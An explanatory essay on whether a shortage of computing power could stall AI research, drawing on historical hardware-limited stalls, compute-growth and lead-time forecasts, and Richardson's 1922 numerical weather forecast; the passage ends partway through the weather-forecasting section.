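# Could a Shortage of Computing Power Stall AI Research? Past Hardware-Limited Stalls and the Present Risk

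## What a hardware-limited stall is and how computing power is measured

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) test their ideas by running programs, and today's leading programs need enormous amounts of calculation. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run an AI system, or available for those purposes. For years, the compute used for the largest systems has grown much faster than chips have improved, and developers have covered the difference by spending more. They cannot raise their spending at that pace forever. What happens to AI research if the compute it needs grows faster than the compute it can get?

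The worst outcome of a computing shortage would be a technological impasse. The term has no settled definition, but a workable one is a halt or severe slowdown lasting years, in which researchers cannot get the hardware their methods need and no other method makes up for it. A 2022 forecast by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, falls short of an impasse by this definition. CSET thought it almost certain that compute could not keep growing as it had in the previous decade, and it doubted that efficiency gains would fully offset the slowdown. But it still expected progress from more efficient hardware and algorithms and from programs for particular applications, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

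A hardware-limited stall is a past period in which a line of research made little progress mainly because computers were too slow, small or costly. The best-known claim of one is in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, where the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) described a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when computers became cheaper and far more researchers had one, but the power available to a single AI program hardly changed. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, disagreed. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were good enough for human-level AI, but that AI still needed theoretical breakthroughs.

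### Shortages, winters and slower growth

A shortage is much milder than an impasse. In a shortage, demand exceeds supply at current prices, which leads to queues, rationing or price rises, but supply may still be growing fast. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports an estimate by the group's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. Yet Epoch AI also found that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

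An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI research, whatever its cause. British and American funders caused one in the 1970s when they cut support for work that had disappointed them. Winters and hardware-limited stalls are easy to confuse because each can cause the other. A laboratory that loses its grant can't buy its next computer, and if its programs run too slowly, it has few results to show funders.

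AI progress can also slow without stopping. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts this kind of slowdown. A lead time is the time from deciding to build computing capacity to having it in use. As lead times lengthen, Epoch AI expects compute to grow more slowly and AI progress to slow with it. No threshold in the literature settles when a slowdown is severe enough to count as an impasse, so this is a matter of judgement.

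### Instructions, arithmetic operations and H100-equivalents

For computers of the 1960s through the 1990s the common measure of speed is MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a single order to the processor, such as adding two numbers, copying a value or checking whether A equals B. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives a simplified formula:

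MIPS = clock rate ÷ (cycles per instruction × 1,000,000)

A processor whose clock ticks 5 million times a second, and which needs ten ticks for an average instruction, runs at 0.5 MIPS.

Speeds in instructions per second are hard to compare because instructions differ from machine to machine. Some computers have 200 to 400 instructions and others only 30 to 50, and one instruction from the larger set may do the work of several from the smaller. Manufacturers also advertised "peak" speeds that no useful program reached. The textbook supplement *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS* compares a computer using Intel's i860 chip with one using the rival R3000. The i860 machine looked more than five times faster on peak figures, but the R3000 machine was about 15 percent faster on a standard set of test programs. Engineers rated other computers against the VAX-11/780, a popular 1980s machine known as a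 1-MIPS computer, but when Joel Emer of its maker, DEC, measured it under a normal load, he got 0.5 MIPS.

Modern AI work uses a different unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of calculation, and FLOP per second measures speed. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* calculates a model's training compute, meaning the compute used to produce it, by multiplying the training time, the number of processors, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they actually reach.

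Nvidia's H800 is a GPU, a type of chip that does many calculations at once. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts its peak speed at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and assumes that the main phase of training reaches 15 to 35 percent of that peak. A thousand H800s running for 30 days at 30 percent of peak would therefore perform about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. At the paper's assumed rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, the run would cost between $1.1 million and $2.2 million.

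Nobody can convert Moravec's 1 MIPS exactly into FLOP per second to compare it with the H800. Many instructions involve no arithmetic, and the proportion depends on the program. A machine without circuits for fractional numbers also needed a string of ordinary instructions to multiply two of them, so one computer could achieve many times the FLOP per second of another with the same MIPS rating.

The old ratings are also partly reconstructions. Moravec estimated a computer's power from its memory, its word length (the number of binary digits it handles at once) and its speed at sums:

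power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had a rival formula. As Nordhaus prints it, the formula multiplies memory by (word length − 7) and divides the result by the time for calculation, input and output. Doubling a machine's memory doubles its rating under Knight's formula but raises it by a few percent under Moravec's.

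A fixed exchange rate between MIPS and FLOP per second doesn't work on average either. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that FLOP per second rises as MIPS to the power 0.89, so a thousandfold gain in MIPS went with only about a 470-fold gain in FLOP per second. Writing alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Sandberg had already objected that MIPS depends heavily on the choice of test program and the design of the machine, but accepted it for estimates to the nearest factor of ten. That seems right. An error of a factor of two or three would still leave a large increase between the 1 MIPS that AI programs had in 1990 and the more than 100 they had in 1997, but it could erase a claimed twofold difference in computing power between two laboratories.

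Analysts also need a common unit for adding up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. 8-bit numbers are short, low-precision numbers that suit AI. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

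Like peak MIPS, the H100-equivalent is a peak figure from a specification sheet, and real speed also depends on memory, networking and software. Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6 times in the year when compute capacity measured in H100-equivalents grew 2.6 times.

### Moore's law and what a dollar buys

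Moore's law is the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up processors. People often stretch the law to cover speed and price, which don't always follow the same trend. According to Asterisk, transistor density on the best chips has kept growing exponentially, but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen.

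Price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, is a more useful measure for a researcher on a budget. It can improve even when transistors become more expensive, because designers find ways to get more arithmetic out of each one. Epoch AI compared two Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the recent GB300. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power. Across all AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025, price-performance rose by about 49 percent a year.

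Price-performance can also improve while individual machines barely get faster. In Nordhaus's figures, the median computer doubled in speed between the 1970s and the 1980s, while the cost of a given amount of computation fell more than twelvefold, probably because small, cheap computers made up more of the later sample. During the long stall Moravec describes, the field likewise gained more computers rather than faster ones. So a claim that hardware held back a line of research has to be about the compute its researchers could get, which depends on their budgets and how many people shared the machines, as well as on chip-making.

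### Training, experiments and inference

AI developers use compute to train the models they release, to run experiments that show which ideas work, and to answer users' requests with finished models, which is called inference. Training the released models is a modest part of the spending, though public discussion focuses on it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of its released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and similar work. The shares of FLOP may differ from these shares of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

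Inference competes with research and development for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for inference. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

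A company short of chips can protect one use at the expense of another, and cutting back on experiments may do damage that takes years to show. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) describes several links between hardware and software. One is that the same algorithm performs better on a faster machine. Another is that faster machines let researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, in a given time, so they find better algorithms sooner. This complicates the definition of an impasse, because researchers who run out of compute need some other method to make up for it, and they need compute to find that method.

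### Three tests for blaming the hardware

Research programmes fail for all sorts of reasons, and a slow computer is a comfortable thing to blame. Three questions help to establish how much of a stall was really down to hardware:

1. Did the same method succeed later on faster machines, with little change?
2. Did better-equipped groups do better at the time?
3. What else was missing: data, ideas, money, customers?

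People usually argue that a stall was hardware-limited by pointing to later success on faster machines. Moravec relies heavily on this evidence, noting that personal computers went from 10 MIPS in 1993 to over 100 in 1997 and that machines were suddenly reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. But algorithms also improved over time. Brundage cites Katja Grace's analysis of several domains, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to performance as better hardware. If the program that finally worked was a different one, its success is little evidence of why the old one failed.

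Comparing groups that worked at the same time avoids much of this problem, because they had roughly the same ideas and data. The economist Hanson pressed Moravec on this point. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, Hanson asked, why not dismiss most of the researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? And if it depends on the most powerful computer any researcher had, what was that computer between 1960 and 1990?

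Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that the special machines some laboratories received were a disappointment. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. A group with impressive hardware can therefore have little advantage in speed, and anyone comparing groups has to check how fast their programs actually ran. Rich laboratories also tend to hire better people, so their better results may not be due to their hardware.

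A stall can also have causes other than slow hardware. Hanson noted that many AI researchers had deliberately avoided fields such as chess and speech, which they thought processor speed limited, and had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much their programs knew, which a faster chip would not have changed. Wlodzislaw Duch, a computer scientist who joined the same debate, called speed only one necessary condition and pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but achieved little. Moravec's answer to Hanson's first question makes money a cause as well, because he said that AI could not afford the supercomputers that weapons laboratories and codebreakers had.

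A claim that passes only the test of later success is weak, because the test shows what was enough in the later year but not what was lacking earlier. Suppose a speech recogniser fails in 1970 and a near-identical program works in 1995, on a computer a hundred times faster and with a large collection of recordings that nobody had made in 1970. Even with the 1995 computer, the program may well have failed in 1970 because it lacked the recordings. Selection also biases the evidence, since people remember the old methods that later worked on fast machines and seldom write up the ones that failed again when somebody retried them. The test is more decisive when a method fails it. If the program still does not work on a far faster computer, something other than speed was holding it back.

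## How a gap between chip improvement and demand would slow AI research

### Where growth in training compute comes from

To get the yearly growth of training compute, multiply the yearly growth of the things it depends on:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × change in run length × change in utilisation

Spending here means the purchase price of the chips. If a developer rents them by the hour instead, spending already includes the added cost of a longer run.

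Suppose that training compute grows fourfold each year, price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 each year, and run length and utilisation stay the same. Spending must then grow about threefold each year (4 ÷ 1.35). A developer that trains on $1 billion worth of chips today would need $1 trillion worth in about 6.3 years. If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance. Its doubling time would rise from six months to about 2.3 years, and a fourfold increase would take more than four and a half years instead of one.

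Newer figures are slightly more favorable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment grows by a factor of about 2.5. Multiplied together, these rates come close to the fourfold annual growth in compute for the largest training runs. The hardware figure agrees with Epoch AI's 49 percent a year. At these rates, spending would take about seven and a half years to rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion, and compute would double every 1.7 years after spending levels off.

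Longer runs and better utilisation provide only one-time gains. A developer that extends its runs from three months to six doubles the compute for each run, an increase it used to get every half a year, and then has to find the next doubling somewhere else. Utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, so a run that reaches 35 percent today can improve by less than a factor of three.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which would be fast enough for their spending to keep tripling. But the paper adds that most of the money these companies spend comes from outside investors rather than customers. The growth of compute therefore depends on investors' expectations, which can change much faster than sales.

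Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Multiplying this threefold gain by the growth in hardware and investment gives the growth of "effective compute", which is about 11-fold a year. If investment froze and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. A freeze would slow this growth far more if algorithmic progress itself needed growing amounts of compute, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

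### Lead times

Spending could slow down well before the money runs out. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho made this argument for Epoch AI in 2025. Nobody knows what a system a thousand times larger would earn, so investors are likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting products to reach customers, and then decide whether to pay for another. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that take longer to build:

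| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

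Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in investment adds about one year of lead time, based on a rise from no lead time at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, which is four tenfold increases. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Longer lead times would push this back to around 2035, because the delays add up from one round of investment to the next.

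Training runs could keep growing for a while after growth in the total stock of chips slowed. Epoch AI thinks developers could scale them fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. They have room to do this because final training runs are a modest part of research spending, but the chips would have to come from experiments or from serving customers.

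Edelman and Ho give several reasons to doubt their own estimate. Investors might be able to use better benchmarks to judge what a model is worth before anyone sells it. Builders can also work faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the typical one or two years. Developers could apply for permits before they have the funding, and a government could pay to speed everything up. Their one-year figure is also shaky, because later in the same article they give eight months per tenfold increase and call four months plausible.

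Colossus is good evidence that determined companies can shorten the times in the middle rows of the table, but we can learn little from it about the last row. xAI could build so fast only because another company had already made the chips. American chip factories built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct, not counting permits and planning.

### A model linking compute to the length of tasks

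*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a short model to estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

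The model has two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The second assumption is that experiments drive algorithmic progress:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

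Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. When experimental compute grows faster than the algorithms can keep up with, this ratio rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. When the algorithms get ahead, the ratio falls and progress slows. It settles down where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

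At the current pace of compute growth, this adjustment has a half-life of months.

Next, let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent. The time horizon then grows at γ times the combined growth rate of C and A. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g, the result is

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025, which implies that γ held steady too. If γ stays steady, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With those values, each doubling of compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.85.

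They tested part of this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same algorithms within its family and varied the compute, so the time horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, accounted for 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points. The line flattened slightly at the top. Meta had trained its small and large models on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size, which affects how efficiently training uses compute, changed along the line. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95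 percent.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, because the test covered only two families and some flattening remained. The test also addresses only the first assumption. It shows roughly what more compute does when the algorithms stay the same, but it provides no evidence that experiments are the bottleneck in discovering better algorithms.

Under these forecasts, AI would reach a time horizon of one month at 50 percent reliability in 2029 if compute kept to its old trend, and in 2033 with the expected slowdown. For month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

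All these dates depend on how much OpenAI spends. Whitfill and colleagues used the company's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assumed that price-performance would improve as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that.

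Spending in 2026 can therefore show whether the industry is keeping up the fast growth that should come before the slowdown, though it can't confirm the slowdown itself. Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that this growth is continuing. Excluding the cost of serving customers, the company spent about $6 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than OpenAI spent on research compute in all of 2024. This evidence is only indirect, since the projection was OpenAI's. However, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, while OpenAI's research compute had been growing roughly 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the time horizon. Staying on that trend would take a rising share of the world's chips.

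The second assumption greatly affects how much progress would slow if investment stopped growing. In a simple calculation using Genewein and colleagues' growth figures, the doubling time of the time horizon would rise from seven months to about eleven if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. It would rise to almost two years if algorithmic progress slowed along with compute, as in Whitfill's model. A two-year doubling time might count as a severe slowdown, though AI would still be improving in both cases.

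### How much past progress came from compute

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared performance with computing power in five fields over several decades. Thompson had argued in 2020 that deep learning also relied heavily on growing compute.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power explains | Data points |
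|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points of Elo, a rating of playing strength | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 points of Elo | 49% | 104 |
| Weather forecasting | temperature error about 0.3°F smaller | 73–94% | 18–22 for each forecast range |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

In each field, every tenfold increase in computing power was accompanied by a gain of about the same size, so steady progress required exponential growth in computing power. For a long time, cheaper chips offset much of the cost. If chips stopped getting cheaper, each step would cost ten times as much as the one before. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow as chip improvement slows.

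The evidence is uneven. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues searched about 200 papers and found computing figures for only five systems. For oil, they hoped to study four companies but had usable data only for BP, and the 85 percent is a share of what remained after they removed the long-term trend. More generally, computing power and performance both rose over time, and any two rising quantities will correlate. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields have established the causal link by experiment. The American weather agency, for example, tests whether longer calculations improve its forecasts as part of the case for buying a faster computer. The owners of these systems also paid more and more for them, which would be unlikely if the spending brought no benefit.

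That is convincing, but it doesn't tell us what would have happened if computing power had stopped growing. Thompson and colleagues' figures credit computing power with the changes in algorithms that programmers made to take advantage of it. Chess shows how large the contribution of algorithms can be. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second to win a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to a later study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer. Better ideas could therefore have replaced nearly all of Deep Blue's hardware. It is harder to say whether anyone would have had those ideas without decades of faster machines to try them on.

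The evidence for language models is more direct. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of this gain. They undid the improvements in a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, they saved a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the standard type of network before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7. Even after allowing for changes they had not tested, the researchers could explain a factor of less than 100.

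Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes and found most of the missing gain. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the LSTM grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute used in 2023 training runs gives a factor of 352. Developers had also been putting too much of their compute into model size, and in 2022 they learned to increase training data in step with it, which gained another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold improvement that the researchers could reconstruct.

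If this is right, limits on compute hurt algorithmic progress in two ways. Researchers with small budgets benefit little from the best methods, and they may never discover them, because a method that is transformative at large scale can look unremarkable in a small trial. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the second point. It classifies algorithmic advances by whether they depend on large amounts of compute, and most of the important ones do. In tests, the compute-dependent advances did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every size.

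Genewein and colleagues read this history differently, attributing the efficiency gains largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they removed the changes and measured the effect. But their largest estimate comes from extending a trend far beyond their experiments, which used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They did not test better training data, a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and their study stops in 2023, so it does not cover models that reason at length before answering.

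Cunningham and colleagues raise a more interesting objection. They accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large scale, and describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the level of algorithmic progress and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. However, they also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had stopped growing, researchers would have had reason to look for other methods.

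*Rethinking LLM Advancement* likewise predicts that researchers will turn to compute-independent advances if hardware stops improving. Nobody knows how many of these are left to find. Those that Gundlach and colleagues measured give a combined gain of less than tenfold. That is small for a decade of work, but for most of that decade few people at the leading companies needed such advances.

### Whether AI researchers could replace scarce compute

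AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. Some people expect that a huge number of these AI researchers would make up for scarce compute by having better ideas and wasting fewer experiments on bad ones. Sceptics reply that compute would still limit how many experiments they could run. A laboratory with enough chips for ten large experiments a month can run only ten, however many researchers it has.

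Economists frame this disagreement in terms of the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, compute and researchers can largely replace each other. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, so a fixed supply of compute caps research effort no matter how many researchers there are.

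Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from hiring and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, the estimate is 2.58, which would mean that researchers could replace compute quite easily. But a useful experiment in 2024 had to be much larger than one in 2014, because the models were larger. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted the number of experiments near the size of the best models, the estimate fell to about zero. This would imply that extra researchers without extra experiments produce no additional algorithmic progress.

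The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and since companies rarely publish their research compute, Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. A constant error in that fraction would not bias the estimates. But if the true fraction changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because a fixed fraction implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

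Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI would have to help research for progress to keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers or compute. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn triple effective research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported becoming about four times as productive. That is 9 percent per point, and the true figure is probably lower still because the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate.

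So AI does not yet look able to drive accelerating progress on a fixed supply of compute, though Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. In their model, progress below the threshold gradually slows but does not stop. Experimental compute could still become a bottleneck as AI takes over more of the work, and some models of the process leave out this possibility. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, covers only the conditions under which AI can replace human thinking in research.

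The time it takes to develop a new AI model also limits progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the boost that better AI gives to later research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the boost is larger, improvements build on themselves. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more compute speeds up progress without affecting this balance. But an improvement boosts later research only once it is part of a new AI model. If the boost is twice as large as the rate at which progress gets harder and a new AI model takes six months to develop, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much research goes on in between. A shortage that lengthened development would lower this maximum growth rate. Burtsev also notes that a lack of experimental capacity can stop good ideas from reaching the next AI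 model, which would weaken the boost.

Two reports from November 2026 show how close automated research may be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference.

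These agents use the computing power they are supposed to save. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or around $600,000 over a working year, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Cunningham and colleagues quote an earlier OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company presumably thinks the agents are worth the compute. But its total compute was also growing, so its experience doesn't show what the agents could achieve if compute stopped growing.

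The other report is the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines after changing them only slightly a few months earlier. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, automated researchers will arrive before OpenAI's projected compute growth begins to slow around 2028. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only while compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, so the delays they predict could be out of date before compute growth slows.

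## Weather forecasting before electronic computers, 1922–1950

Weather forecasting is a useful comparison from outside AI because the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published the whole calculation in 1922, decades before any machine could finish it in time. He also estimated the workforce it would need. The meteorologist Peter Lynch has since used a computer to repeat Richardson's forecast and the first electronic-computer forecasts, made in 1950. These re-creations help distinguish the effects of slow hardware from the effects of gaps in scientific knowledge.

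### Richardson's method and forecast

Forecasters in Richardson's day relied on maps and experience. The British Meteorological Office, where he worked, kept an index of old weather maps so that forecasters could find a day like the present one and assume that the weather would develop in the same way. In 1904 the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes had proposed calculating the weather from the laws of physics instead, but he saw no practical way to solve the equations numerically and planned to use charts. Richardson found a way to do it with arithmetic. Lynch (2006), in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, a chapter named after Richardson's own book, describes the steps:

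1. Divide the atmosphere into cells. Richardson's columns measured 3 degrees of longitude by 200 km, which gives 12,000 columns for the globe, and he cut each column into five layers.
2. Describe the air in each cell by seven numbers: its pressure, temperature, density and water content, and its speed eastward, northward and upward.
3. Use seven equations to calculate how fast each number is changing. The exact equations contain rates of change from place to place, so Richardson replaced these with differences between neighbouring cells divided by the distance between them.
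4. Use the rates of change to move a short time ahead, then repeat the calculation from the new numbers.

For the last step Richardson used a rule that Lynch (2004), in *Richardson's Forecast*, writes in roughly this form:

next value = previous value + 2 × time step × current rate of change

With a time step of three hours, the rule jumps six hours, from three hours before the present to three hours after it.

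Richardson tested his method during the First World War, between shifts as an ambulance driver in France. He started from observations for the morning of 20 May 1910 and used a slide rule to work out the changes in two columns over central Europe, one for pressure and one for wind, filling 23 forms. He calculated that surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,000 hPa, and the real change that morning was less than 1 hPa.

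Richardson wrote that the work took "the best part of six weeks". He thought that practised people could calculate ten times faster, so 32 of them could handle two columns in three hours. Lynch (1993) points out in *Richardson's Forecast-factory* that these figures imply Richardson himself needed 960 hours, or nearly six weeks without sleep. Lynch thinks it more likely that Richardson spent about ten hours a week on it for two years.

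Richardson estimated that keeping pace with the weather over the whole globe would take 64,000 people. He allotted 32 people to each of 2,000 places and left out much of the tropics, where he thought the weather was easy to foresee. Lynch found that this estimate covers only one hemisphere. Covering the whole globe, including the tropics, would take 204,800 people for 6,400 places. They would still finish each forecast just as the weather arrived, and producing forecasts five times faster would take more than a million people.

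### Why the forecast failed

The pressure at the ground depends on the weight of the air above, so it rises when more air flows into a column than out of it. These flows are large and almost cancel, and a small error in either one ruins the difference between them. Max Margules, an Austrian meteorologist, had warned in 1904 that nobody could measure winds accurately enough to predict pressure in this way. The sensitivity is easy to work out. Suppose the wind entering one side of a 200 km column is 1 metre per second faster, at every height, than the wind leaving the other side:

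pressure change in six hours = 1,000 hPa × (1 ÷ 200,000) × 21,600 seconds = 108 hPa

An error of little more than 1 metre per second could therefore account for Richardson's result.

In the real atmosphere, wind and pressure are nearly balanced. When they are not, gravity waves, which resemble ocean swell, quickly spread the surplus air. Richardson's starting winds and pressures did not balance, so his data contained large gravity waves that were absent from the actual weather of 20 May 1910. He then took the rate of change at one instant and assumed it would continue for six hours. Lynch compares this to watching a wave lift the sea by a metre in a second and concluding that the tide will rise 20 km.

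In *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, Lynch (2007) tested this explanation by programming a computer with Richardson's grid and main equations. Using Richardson's data, the program gave a pressure rise of 145.4 hPa, against his 145.1, so he had made hardly any mistakes in two years of arithmetic. When Lynch filtered the rapid oscillations out of the starting data and ran the program again, it gave a fall of 0.9 hPa. This is strong evidence that the starting data caused the absurd result. Richardson had suspected this, and his book has a three-page chapter on ways to smooth the data, but he had not yet applied any of them.

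A longer forecast would have run into a second problem. In 1928 the mathematicians Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy published a condition that a calculation of this kind must meet to remain stable. In its simplest form it is

time step < cell width ÷ speed of the fastest wave

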